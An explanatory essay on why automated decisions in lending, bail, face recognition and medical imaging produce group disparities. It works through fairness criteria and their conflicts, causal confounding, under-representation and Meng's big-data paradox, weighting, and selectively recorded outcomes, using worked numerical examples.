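# Representativeness, causality and confounding behind fairness failures in algorithmic decisions

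## The argument and the concepts needed to test it

Banks, courts, employers, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, who gets an interview and who receives extra care. Such a model uses patterns in records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome, such as repaying a loan, is for a new person. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) cites a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially disparate. But these systems also often produce different results for different groups. A group here means people who share a value of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. A common explanation for the differences is "biased data", a phrase with two meanings.

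### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, an estimate is biased if on average it misses the true value. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Amazon predicting delivery times that are consistently a few hours too early. Those predictions would be biased, but nobody would call them unjust. Their other Amazon example is a 2016 investigation of free same-day delivery, which found that in many US cities the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon replied that it had based its decisions on efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. The pattern could be objectionable even if that reply was true and every cost estimate behind it was accurate.

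*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias from societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. Societal bias is in the world itself, so accurate data will record it. The two can overlap. For example, arrests are a poor measure of crime, and if the police target one racial group, the error is larger for that group. Measuring crime perfectly would remove the statistical bias, but crime rates would still reflect social conditions, including how the law defines crime.

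### Unfairness as a data problem

The strong form of the argument is that unfairness in automated decisions is a data problem. On this view, a model reproduces whatever is in its records, so representative and accurate records would remove the unfair differences. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an article on US employment discrimination law, contains the closest thing to a slogan for this view: "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with."

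Barocas and Selbst do not hold the strong form, however. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, sorts discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". A model is not good enough if, say, the employer's files contain so few successful older workers that it never picks up the credentials typical of them. The "too good" case is harder for the data argument because the prediction is already accurate, so better data would not help. For example, Evolv, a firm that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. US neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can correlate strongly with race. Evolv dropped the variable, while other companies kept using it. Anyone who thinks it unfair to reject applicants because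 of how far they live from work has to give up the strong form.

The weaker, defensible form of the argument is that many observed disparities cannot be explained or repaired without asking how the data arose and what caused what. Statisticians have made this point about AI in general. In *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?*, Friedrich, Antes and colleagues (2020) complain that AI work often concentrates on analysis and neglects study design and the interpretation of results. They also reject the idea that a big enough dataset is automatically representative. One of their examples is the Apple Heart Study, which tested whether a watch could detect atrial fibrillation. It had more than 400,000 participants, but their average age was 41, and the condition occurs almost exclusively in people over 65. They discuss fairness in only a few lines, listing discrimination against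 minorities and a lack of "sufficient causality" among the things that make an application ethically doubtful.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give a short proof that more of the same data may not help. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records but differ in the quantity of interest. In lending, the applicants a bank refuses might have repaid 40% of the time in one world and 70% in the other, but a bank that observes only the loans it approves would have the same records in both. As the data grow, a reliable estimator's chance of landing near 40% in the first world would have to approach one, and so would its chance of landing near 70% in the second. But the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so each of these chances is also the same in both. The two chances cannot add up to more than one, so they cannot both approach one. A larger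 model or more computing power does not change this. Only new kinds of data, outside evidence or stronger assumptions can settle the question. Without these, the analyst can ask a different question or report a range.

Machine-learning researchers have reached a related position from practice. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues observe that work on bias often shrinks to enforcing an arbitrarily chosen fairness metric. They favour tracing problems to their source throughout the process of building a model. This only partly supports the defensible form of the argument, because the sources they have in mind include design choices as well as data.

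### One loan application

Before a woman applies to a bank for a loan, lenders have already aimed their offers at some people and not others. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such screening can itself discriminate. The system's target population is the people about whom it will make decisions. The bank's records cover earlier customers, perhaps with few like her among them. Data are representative if their relevant distributions match those of the target population, although Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find other meanings of the word that run from "typical" to "inclusive". Under-representation enters at this stage, as does selection bias, the distortion that arises when inclusion in the data depends on variables related to the question.

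The details that the bank holds about her, such as income and credit history, can also mislead. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, and loans repaid outside the banking system do not show up in a credit file. Deleting her sex from the file does not help much, because many features that each correlate slightly with a protected attribute can together predict it accurately, as Barocas and colleagues show.

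The model also needs a label, the recorded outcome that it learns to predict. The bank wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but it cannot observe this directly. One large Federal Reserve dataset on credit scores instead records whether people fell 90 days or more behind on an account, or had a new collection agency account or public record item. An outcome used in place of the one of interest is called a proxy label. The bank also observes repayment only for people it lent to. Outcomes that exist only for people who received a particular past decision are called selective labels.

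Training then fits a function that turns her details into a score, which estimates the probability that she will repay. The fitting procedure uses any association that improves prediction, whether or not the feature influences repayment, which is how confounding enters the model. The choice of functional form can also change the estimated disparity between groups. The trained model may have an error gap, meaning that its error rate or another performance measure differs between groups. This gap can come from an ill-suited model, too few examples or an outcome that is inherently hard to predict.

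Suppose her score is 0.4. The bank compares it with a threshold that depends on what mistakes cost. Barocas and colleagues assume for illustration that a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan to someone with score s is profitable on average only if s is greater than 6(1 − s), so the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the bank refuses her. It could have offered a longer loan at lower interest, but its system allowed only yes or no. The bank will never learn whether she would have repaid, so its next model will have no outcome for her. If an auditor compares refusals between groups, third variables can also distort that comparison.

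### Three fairness criteria and a conflict between them

The auditor needs a definition of equal treatment. The table below gives invented counts for 100 applicants from each of two groups. The model gives everyone a score of either 0.9 or 0.4, and the bank approves those with 0.9. The table includes what the refused applicants would have done, which a real auditor could not observe.

| | Group A | Group B |
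|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (approved), would repay | 72 | 36 |
| Score 0.9 (approved), would default | 8 | 4 |
| Score 0.4 (refused), would repay | 8 | 24 |
| Score 0.4 (refused), would default | 12 | 36 |

Write G for the group, S for the score, D = 1 for approval and Y = 1 for repayment.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The bank fails this test because its rates are 80% and 40%. The criterion's weakness is that it ignores Y. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that picks applicants at the same rate from two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company passes the test while building up a bad track record for the group in which it chose carelessly.

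Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1, this is the true positive rate, the bank's approval rate among applicants who would repay. It is 90% in group A (72 out of 80) and 60% in group B (36 out of 60). For y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the bank's approval rate among applicants who would default. It is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. Both rates differ between the groups, so the bank fails the criterion for both values of y.

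Calibration within groups requires that a score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Here the bank passes. Of the people with score 0.9, 90% repay in both groups, and of those with 0.4, 40% do.

The failure on equalized odds is no accident of these numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

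FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the lending case, p is the share of a group that would repay, PPV is the share of approved applicants who repay, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The right-hand side is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.4 for group A, where p is 0.8, and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B, where p is 0.6. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

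In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove the corresponding result for scores. They require calibration within each group, the same average score x for would-be repayers in both groups, and the same average score y for would-be defaulters in both groups. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its repayment rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Groups with different repayment rates can both satisfy this only if y = 0 and x = 1, which is perfect prediction. The same conflict underlay the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the US.

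A bank can keep its calibrated score and still equalize the odds of its decisions, but only by treating people with the same score differently. In the example, it could approve 10 in 13 of the group A applicants who score 0.9, all of the group B applicants who score 0.9, and 3 in 13 of the group B applicants who score 0.4. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%. But 90% of the approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 77% in group B.

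This seriously limits the data argument. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the procedure already has the true probability for every combination of features, so a larger sample cannot remove the conflict between the criteria. Better data could still help, since more informative features would bring prediction closer to perfect, and a better label might shrink a difference in outcome rates that came from bad measurement. If a real difference remains, someone has to choose between the criteria. Chouldechova makes a similar point when she calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

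### Confounders, mediators and colliders

An auditor can calculate all three criteria from a table of groups, scores, decisions and outcomes, so none of them shows what caused a disparity. The gap between 80% and 40% might come from a lender who deliberately marks down group B, or from wage differences that predate the application. To tell such explanations apart, researchers draw a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow stands for an assumption that one variable affects another. Most of the analysis relies on three small graphs.

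A confounder is a common cause of two variables, with an arrow to each: X ← Z → Y. It produces an association between X and Y beyond any effect of one on the other. Barocas and colleagues invent a population in which half the people exercise, and those who do are never overweight and never get heart disease. Everyone else has a one-in-three chance of each, independently. Heart disease then affects 1/6 of the population but 1/3 of overweight people. Yet if someone made the whole population overweight and left exercise alone, the rate would stay at 1/6. Exercise is the confounder. The usual remedy is to control for it, which means estimating the effect of X separately at each value of Z and then averaging, with each value weighted by its share of the population:

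P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x, as opposed to finding it there.

A mediator is a variable Z on the path from X to Y (X → Z → Y). Controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, argued before the US Supreme Court in 1970, a company required a high school diploma for certain better-paid jobs. Fewer members of ethnic minorities had one, so race influenced employment through the diploma. Comparing only applicants with the same schooling would have hidden this. The Court found that business necessity did not justify the requirement, and treated the path through the diploma as discrimination. A graph can show that such a path exists, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a separate judgement.

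A collider is a variable that two others affect: X → Z ← Y. It does not by itself create an association between X and Y, but controlling for it, or looking only at cases with one value of it, can. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a good credit history. Among applicants, half have a high income, half have a good credit history, and the two are unrelated. Among approved borrowers, everyone with a low income has a good credit history, but only half of those with a high income do. An analyst who used only the approved files would conclude that poorer people have better credit histories, though this is false among applicants.

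## Training data that under-represent some groups

The bank's records may contain few people like the woman in the loan example. Collecting more representative data may not fix this, because a dataset can be representative in one sense of the word but not in another. Chasalow and Levy trace the word "representative" through more than a century of statistics and politics, and advise using it sparingly.

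### A miniature, full coverage or enough cases

In one sense, a representative dataset is a miniature of the target population, with every group in its true proportion. The statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer had this sense in mind when he proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and it is the default sense here. No sample can match the population on every variable and every combination of variables, so someone has to choose which variables matter.

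Coverage is the weaker requirement that every relevant group appear in the data. Helen and Robert Lynd's *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, did not meet it. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they excluded Muncie's Black residents from their results.

In a third sense, data are representative if they contain enough cases of each group for a model to learn from. Chasalow and Levy give the example of "user-representative" datasets, a term that Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji coined for data that represent every subgroup of users equally.

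These demands can conflict. Suppose a bank has 100,000 borrowers, 95,000 in group A and 5,000 in group B. The default rate is 10% in A and 20% in B, and the bank can afford to prepare 2,000 records for training.

| | Group A records | Group B records | Expected defaults in B | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 95,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10.5% |
| Miniature | 1,900 | 100 | 20 | 10.5% |
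| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 15% |
| Bare coverage | 1,999 | 1 | 0 or 1 | about 10% |

The miniature gets the overall rate right but has only 20 defaults from group B. Dividing group B by sex and five age bands leaves an average of two defaults per cell. Training makes this worse, because it usually minimises the average error over all records. Group A has 19 times as many records, so the same improvement per person counts 19 times as much for group A as for group B. If one simple rule cannot fit both groups, the model will mostly fit group A. A sample with equal numbers from each group has ten times as many defaults from group B, but it overstates the bank's overall default rate by almost half.

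Even a perfectly representative sample describes the past. In the 1880s, US life insurers charged African Americans the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other data. Activists won anti-discrimination laws in several northern states, beginning in 1884. As Chasalow and Levy recount, the activists argued that death rates could change now that slavery was over, and that equal treatment was a right whatever the rates were. Newer data could have tested only the first argument.

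### Why a larger dataset does not cure selection

Under-representation can matter even in a very large dataset. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) takes up statisticians' question of whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate over a non-random dataset that covers 80% of the population. He answers with an identity for the error of an average.

Let Y be the outcome, and let R be 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Write f for the fraction of the population that the dataset records, σ for the standard deviation of Y in the population, and ρ for the correlation between R and Y. Then:

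mean of Y in the data − mean of Y in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The proof starts from the mean among recorded people, which is the population average of R × Y divided by f. The error is therefore the covariance of R and Y divided by f. This covariance equals the correlation between R and Y multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The formula holds for any dataset, however people came to be in it, provided the recorded values are correct.

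Suppose that half the population has some characteristic, so σ is 0.5, and that the dataset covers 1% of people with a correlation of 0.005. The square root is √99, or about 9.95, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025, which is 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of n people has a standard error of 0.5/√n, which also comes to 0.025 when n is 400. More generally, Meng's effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate, is approximately:

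n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

These numbers are close to a real case. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 election survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate from the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible US voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

In the example, a correlation of 0.005 arises if 0.95% of people with the characteristic and 1.05% of people without it enter the data, a difference that would be hard to notice. The usual 95% confidence interval for 2.3 million records extends only about 0.06 percentage points either side of the estimate, so it would miss the true value by a wide margin. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a misleading estimate.

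This kind of selection can create a false disparity between groups. Suppose half of each group has an illness. If a health dataset records sick and healthy members of group A at the same rate, but records 0.95% of the sick members of group B and 1.05% of the healthy ones, the illness will appear 2.5 percentage points less common in group B. Recording ten times as many people at the same relative rates would not change this gap.

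An analyst cannot find ρ from the dataset alone, because everyone in it has R = 1 and it has no direct information about how recorded and unrecorded people differ. Elections are unusual because the true average becomes known afterwards.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used the 2024 US election to test whether matching on demographics fixes under-representation. The Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people, matches each person drawn from census data to the most similar member of a polling firm's panel, using characteristics such as gender and race. Trump voters were still under-represented. In Texas, the 4,222 respondents gave an estimate of his vote share about as accurate as a random sample of 19 people would, and no state's effective sample size was above 22. Some of the shortfall came from turnout, and correcting for it moved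 the average correlation between voting for Trump and being in the survey from −0.0044 to −0.0030. The remaining correlation suggests that, among people with similar demographics, Trump voters were less likely to be in the survey.

*Big Data, Big Problems* (2021) responds to an analysis of two huge US surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination while a much smaller poll was more accurate. It objects that the correlation in the identity ignores survey errors other than sampling bias, and that a survey with an inaccurate national average can still be useful for tracking trends. Meng partly agrees, since he defines data quality relative to a particular study and sets aside false answers as a harder problem.

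The identity also concerns averages, whereas a predictive model estimates outcomes for people with given features. Suppose a bank's records include too many young customers but, at each age, being in the records is unrelated to repayment. The average repayment rate will be wrong, but the rate at each age will be right. If being in the records depends on repayment even among people with the same features, the model's estimates will be wrong too. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) likewise argues that more data cannot make up for biased sampling in machine learning.

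### Face analysis

The best-known evidence on under-representation comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing benchmark and 86% of another, so they built their own from 1,270 photos of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, which made one of the systems, then balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

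Recognising a person is a different task from classifying gender, and the main evidence on it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST runs companies' algorithms on large collections of photos that the companies cannot see. In 2019, it found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page describes the current test. An algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a cutoff. NIST sets one cutoff per algorithm so that about 1 in 33,000 comparisons of different people produces a false match overall. It then measures the false match rate separately for 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, comparing people only with others in the same group.

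According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the results as of March 2025, the most accurate algorithm produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 (roughly 1 in 50 compared with 1 in 15,000). Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The rate of failing to match two photos of the same person varied much less between groups.

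More recent results show the same pattern. In *Face Recognition*, a June presentation, NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) reports that among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. When searching a database for people who were not in it, one algorithm returned a false match in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that disparities persisted in NIST's September update even as the ranking of the leading algorithms changed. There has been more progress on the separate task of age estimation, where Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes shrinking disparities among the newest algorithms.

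The largest ratios may be unreliable because few photos are available for a group as narrow as West African women over 65, and dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise. Countries also use different cameras, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial differences his company sees in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. He is not a neutral observer, but NIST's photos are not a sample of any one company's users, which could also explain some of the difference.

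NIST names under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false matches. A model that has seen few faces from a group may not learn the features that tell its members apart. Two strangers from that group would then get a higher similarity score, and more such pairs would pass the cutoff. Consistent with this, Western algorithms have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while algorithms developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces.

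But the Federation of American Scientists also cites experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal performance between sexes or races, and some in which less balanced data gave better and more equal results. Groups with equal numbers of images can still differ in other ways. The BUPT-Balancedface dataset has the same number of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently take up more of the image. Differences in hairstyles and lighting may matter too. Since companies rarely disclose their training data, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap in commercial systems is due to under-representation. NIST's results show that the gaps exist, and Microsoft's experience suggests that better data can sometimes shrink them a lot.

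### Sex balance in chest X-rays

Medical imaging allows a cleaner test because researchers can change the mix of training data while holding other things fixed. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect chest diseases using two public X-ray collections. They set the share of women in the training data at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then tested each model on men and women separately. Models performed worse on whichever sex was under-represented in training. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly worse than with an even split.

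Because the researchers set the proportions, this is much better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of finished commercial products. But an even split may not remove the gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-Based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-Ray Diagnosis?*, found that imbalance was not the only cause of differences in performance between men and women. The models' relative performance on men and women also varied strongly between the two public datasets they studied. This suggests that how hospitals collected or labelled the images also matters, which counting men and women would not reveal.

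### Checking a dataset against its target population

The simplest check compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an influential early face dataset, was 22.5% women. If women are half of the people a system will encounter, their share of the data is less than half of what it should be. The right population for the comparison depends on the system's purpose. For a model that detects a disease, it may be the patients in a registry instead of everyone in the census. Participants in the Apple Heart Study had an average age of 41, which is closer to the average for the general population than to the average for people with atrial fibrillation.

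Training data can match the population on each characteristic separately and still leave out some combinations of them. For example, a dataset could be half women and half men, and half Black and half white, yet contain no Black women and no white men. Analysts should therefore count the records, and the cases of the outcome, in every combination of groups that matters for the decision. These counts soon become small, as with NIST's 50 combinations, so it helps to report them next to any performance figure.

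Missing entries need a separate check. For each field, the analyst can compare the share of blanks between groups, then test whether the complete fields predict which entries are blank. If credit histories are missing mostly for recent immigrants, deleting incomplete records would remove many immigrants from the training data. Filling the gaps with the average credit history would give them a history typical of other people. Missing outcomes raise further problems when an earlier decision determined whose outcomes were observed.

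None of these checks can show whether an entry is missing because of its own value. The analyst can instead use Meng's identity for a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to change a conclusion. With f at 1% and σ at 0.5, a correlation between −0.005 and 0.005 allows an error of up to 2.5 points in either direction. Meng suggests taking plausible correlations from similar datasets where the truth is known. Chooi used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlation had changed little in eight years, but it could change in future.

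### Weighting, and when it fails

If an analyst knows how likely each kind of person was to enter the data, weights can restore the right proportions. Let π(x) be the probability that a person with characteristics x is in the dataset:

π(x) = P(R = 1 | X = x)

Inverse-probability weighting gives each recorded person i the weight wᵢ = 1/π(xᵢ). The weighted average of the outcome is:

Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the people in the dataset

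The bank's equal-numbers dataset includes 1,000 of the 95,000 borrowers in group A and 1,000 of the 5,000 in group B. A borrower in group A had a 1 in 95 chance of inclusion, so each one in the dataset represents 95 borrowers and gets a weight of 95. Each borrower from group B gets a weight of 5. The dataset has 100 defaults from group A and 200 from group B, so the weighted default rate is (95 × 100 + 5 × 200) / 100,000 = 10.5%, which is the correct rate for all 100,000 borrowers.

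In a survey with random selection, the designers know each person's probability of being selected. Chasalow and Levy describe how the statistician Jerzy Neyman helped establish this approach in 1934, treating representativeness as a property of the method and not of the sample. A sample could then be disproportionate and still support correct estimates. For a dataset that nobody designed, analysts have to estimate the selection probabilities, for example by comparing its records with a census sample.

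Uneven weights reduce precision. The statistician Leslie Kish's standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², gives about 1,105 for the bank's 2,000 records. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this measure counts only the precision lost to uneven weights, not any remaining selection bias. Meng's measure differs because it includes that bias.

When the bank trains its model, it can multiply each record's error by the record's weight, so that the total error reflects all 100,000 borrowers. Group B then gets only 5% of the total weight, as in the miniature, so fitting group B well again does little to reduce the total error. The extra records from group B still help, because they give a less noisy picture of the group. To make group B count for more during training, the bank has to choose different weights, and it cannot work out from a census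 how much more group B should count.

Weighting each person by 1/π, where π is their chance of being in the data, requires every kind of person in the target population to have some chance of being included. If a dataset excludes Black women, their π is zero and 1/π is undefined. Giving more weight to white women or Black men helps only if their outcomes resemble those of Black women, an assumption that analysts cannot test with the data. A tiny but positive π causes a milder problem. If π is 1 in 10,000, one unusual person counts as 10,000 people. Analysts often cap such weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

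Weighting also fails if, among people with the same recorded characteristics X, being in the dataset is related to the outcome. This happened in the election survey, because census characteristics did not capture whatever made Trump voters less likely to take part. Adding how people voted to the weights removed most of the error, but this was possible only after the election, when the result was already known.

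A small random sample is often more useful than another large selective one. In the example with a correlation of 0.005, a random sample of 1,600 people who all answered truthfully would have a standard error of 1.25 percentage points, half the error of the dataset of 2.3 million. A bank or hospital could find a random sample of the people missing from its files and record their data. Meng recommends that analysts who combine sources give small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size alone would justify.

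## Outcomes recorded selectively or by a stand-in measure

A bank's records can mislead even when they include every group in the right proportions, because the outcome label may be missing for some people or may measure the wrong thing.

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

Selective labels affect courts as well as lenders, because a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) points out that the people with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of the population.

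De-Arteaga (2018) explains how selectively recorded outcomes affect a model. Suppose X stands for the features in a defendant's file, D = 1 for release and Y = 1 for misconduct before trial. The court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), but a model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). The two are equal if judges decide using only what is in the file. But judges also notice things in the courtroom that nobody writes down, so the two can differ.

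Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Half have a stable home, which the judge learns at the hearing but does not record. If released, 10% of the defendants with a stable home would commit misconduct, compared with 50% of the others. The judge releases only those with a stable home, so the records show a misconduct rate of 10% for this kind of file. A model trained on these records will predict a 10% risk for everyone with such a file, but if the court released all 100, 30% would commit misconduct. Weighting the released defendants to resemble the detained ones would not help, because their files are already the same. If judges relied on unrecorded information more for one group than for another, the model's error would differ in size between the groups.

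Retraining a model on its own decisions can make it more confident without making it more accurate. In a toy example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of person, all of whom have good outcomes. Each round of retraining pushes the model towards the most extreme version of its rule, because the training data include no outcomes for the people it rejected.

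Selective labels also distort the evaluation of a finished model. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Some researchers fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method that assumes a bad outcome for any case that several decision-makers would consistently reject. This is reasonable if their shared judgement is correct, but any prejudice they share will bias the filled-in outcomes.

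### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each get 100 cases:

| | Released | Misconduct among released | Outcomes unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 9 (15%) | 40 |

Even without further assumptions, these figures limit what the missing outcomes could be. If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 16 and 36 of the 100 would have committed misconduct. For the strict judge, the range is 9 to 49. Since the two caseloads are alike apart from chance, the narrower range applies to both.

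Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to compare a model with human judges, in a method they call contraction. It starts with the 80 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The researchers remove the 20 with the highest risk scores from the model, which leaves 60, the same number that the strict judge released. If only 6 of these 60 committed misconduct, the model would have done better than the strict judge, who had 9 cases of misconduct. The method works even if judges have unrecorded reasons for their decisions. But it cannot evaluate a model that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detains.

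To estimate the risk for all defendants, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull look at how misconduct among released defendants changes with leniency. In the example, it rises from 15% to 20% as the release rate rises from 60% to 80%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 25%, the misconduct rate expected for an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases everyone. This implies that 9 of the 20 people whom the lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct. Extending the line is the weak point, since nobody observes how defendants whom every judge detains would behave if released, and a curve could give a different answer.

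Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City. They trained a model without data on race and set it to release 73% of defendants, the city's average. The model's recommended release rate was 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations.

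*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024) found that a conventional model's risk scores were 8% higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. A second model, which removed this gap and corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, had a mean squared error 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. This is good evidence that accounting for how the records arose can improve both fairness and accuracy. But the paper's definition of misconduct includes rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant.

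### Fair in the records, unfair in the population

A developer might try to correct for biased records by adjusting the model until it meets a fairness criterion. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that the model can still be unfair in the full population when the developer checks the criterion on selectively labelled data. They call this "residual unfairness".

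In this invented example, 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the groups have the same mix of credit scores. In the past, loan officers approved all 100 of these applicants in group A. In group B, they approved everyone with a high score but only 15 of the 40 with a medium score.

| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60 | 60 |
| Medium score | 40 | 40 |
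| In the records, high score | 60 | 60 |
| In the records, medium score | 40 | 15 |

Suppose a new model approves only people with high scores. Its true positive rate is 60% in both groups, so applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved in either group. In the records, however, the rate is 60% in group A (60 out of 100) and 80% in group B (60 out of 75), so the model seems to favour group B. To equalise the recorded rates, the developer changes the model to also approve half of the medium scorers in group A, which raises that group's recorded rate to 80%. Among all applicants who would repay, the model now approves 80% in group A but still only 60% in group B, the group that loan officers had treated more harshly.

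Kallus and Zhou call the underlying cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". The officers lent to people in group A with middling scores but demanded high scores from most people in group B. Group B's successful borrowers therefore look unusually strong in the records, and an adjustment based on those records sets too high a standard for the rest of the group. Kallus and Zhou prove that under certain conditions the adjustment always disadvantages the same group as the earlier decisions did.

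Records from Stop, Question, and Frisk, a New York police programme, cover only people whom officers chose to stop. Researchers used these records to train a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people of each race in the records. They then weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct. After weighting, the model still targeted 11% of innocent white people, but it targeted 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

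These percentages are illustrative, because Kallus and Zhou had to assume that stopped people resembled other residents of the same race and precinct in every other feature, including the recorded reasons for suspicion. But police presumably stop people partly because they look more suspicious than their neighbours. A bank that has kept the applications it refused is in a better position, because it can weight approved borrowers to resemble all applicants, as long as approval depended only on recorded features.

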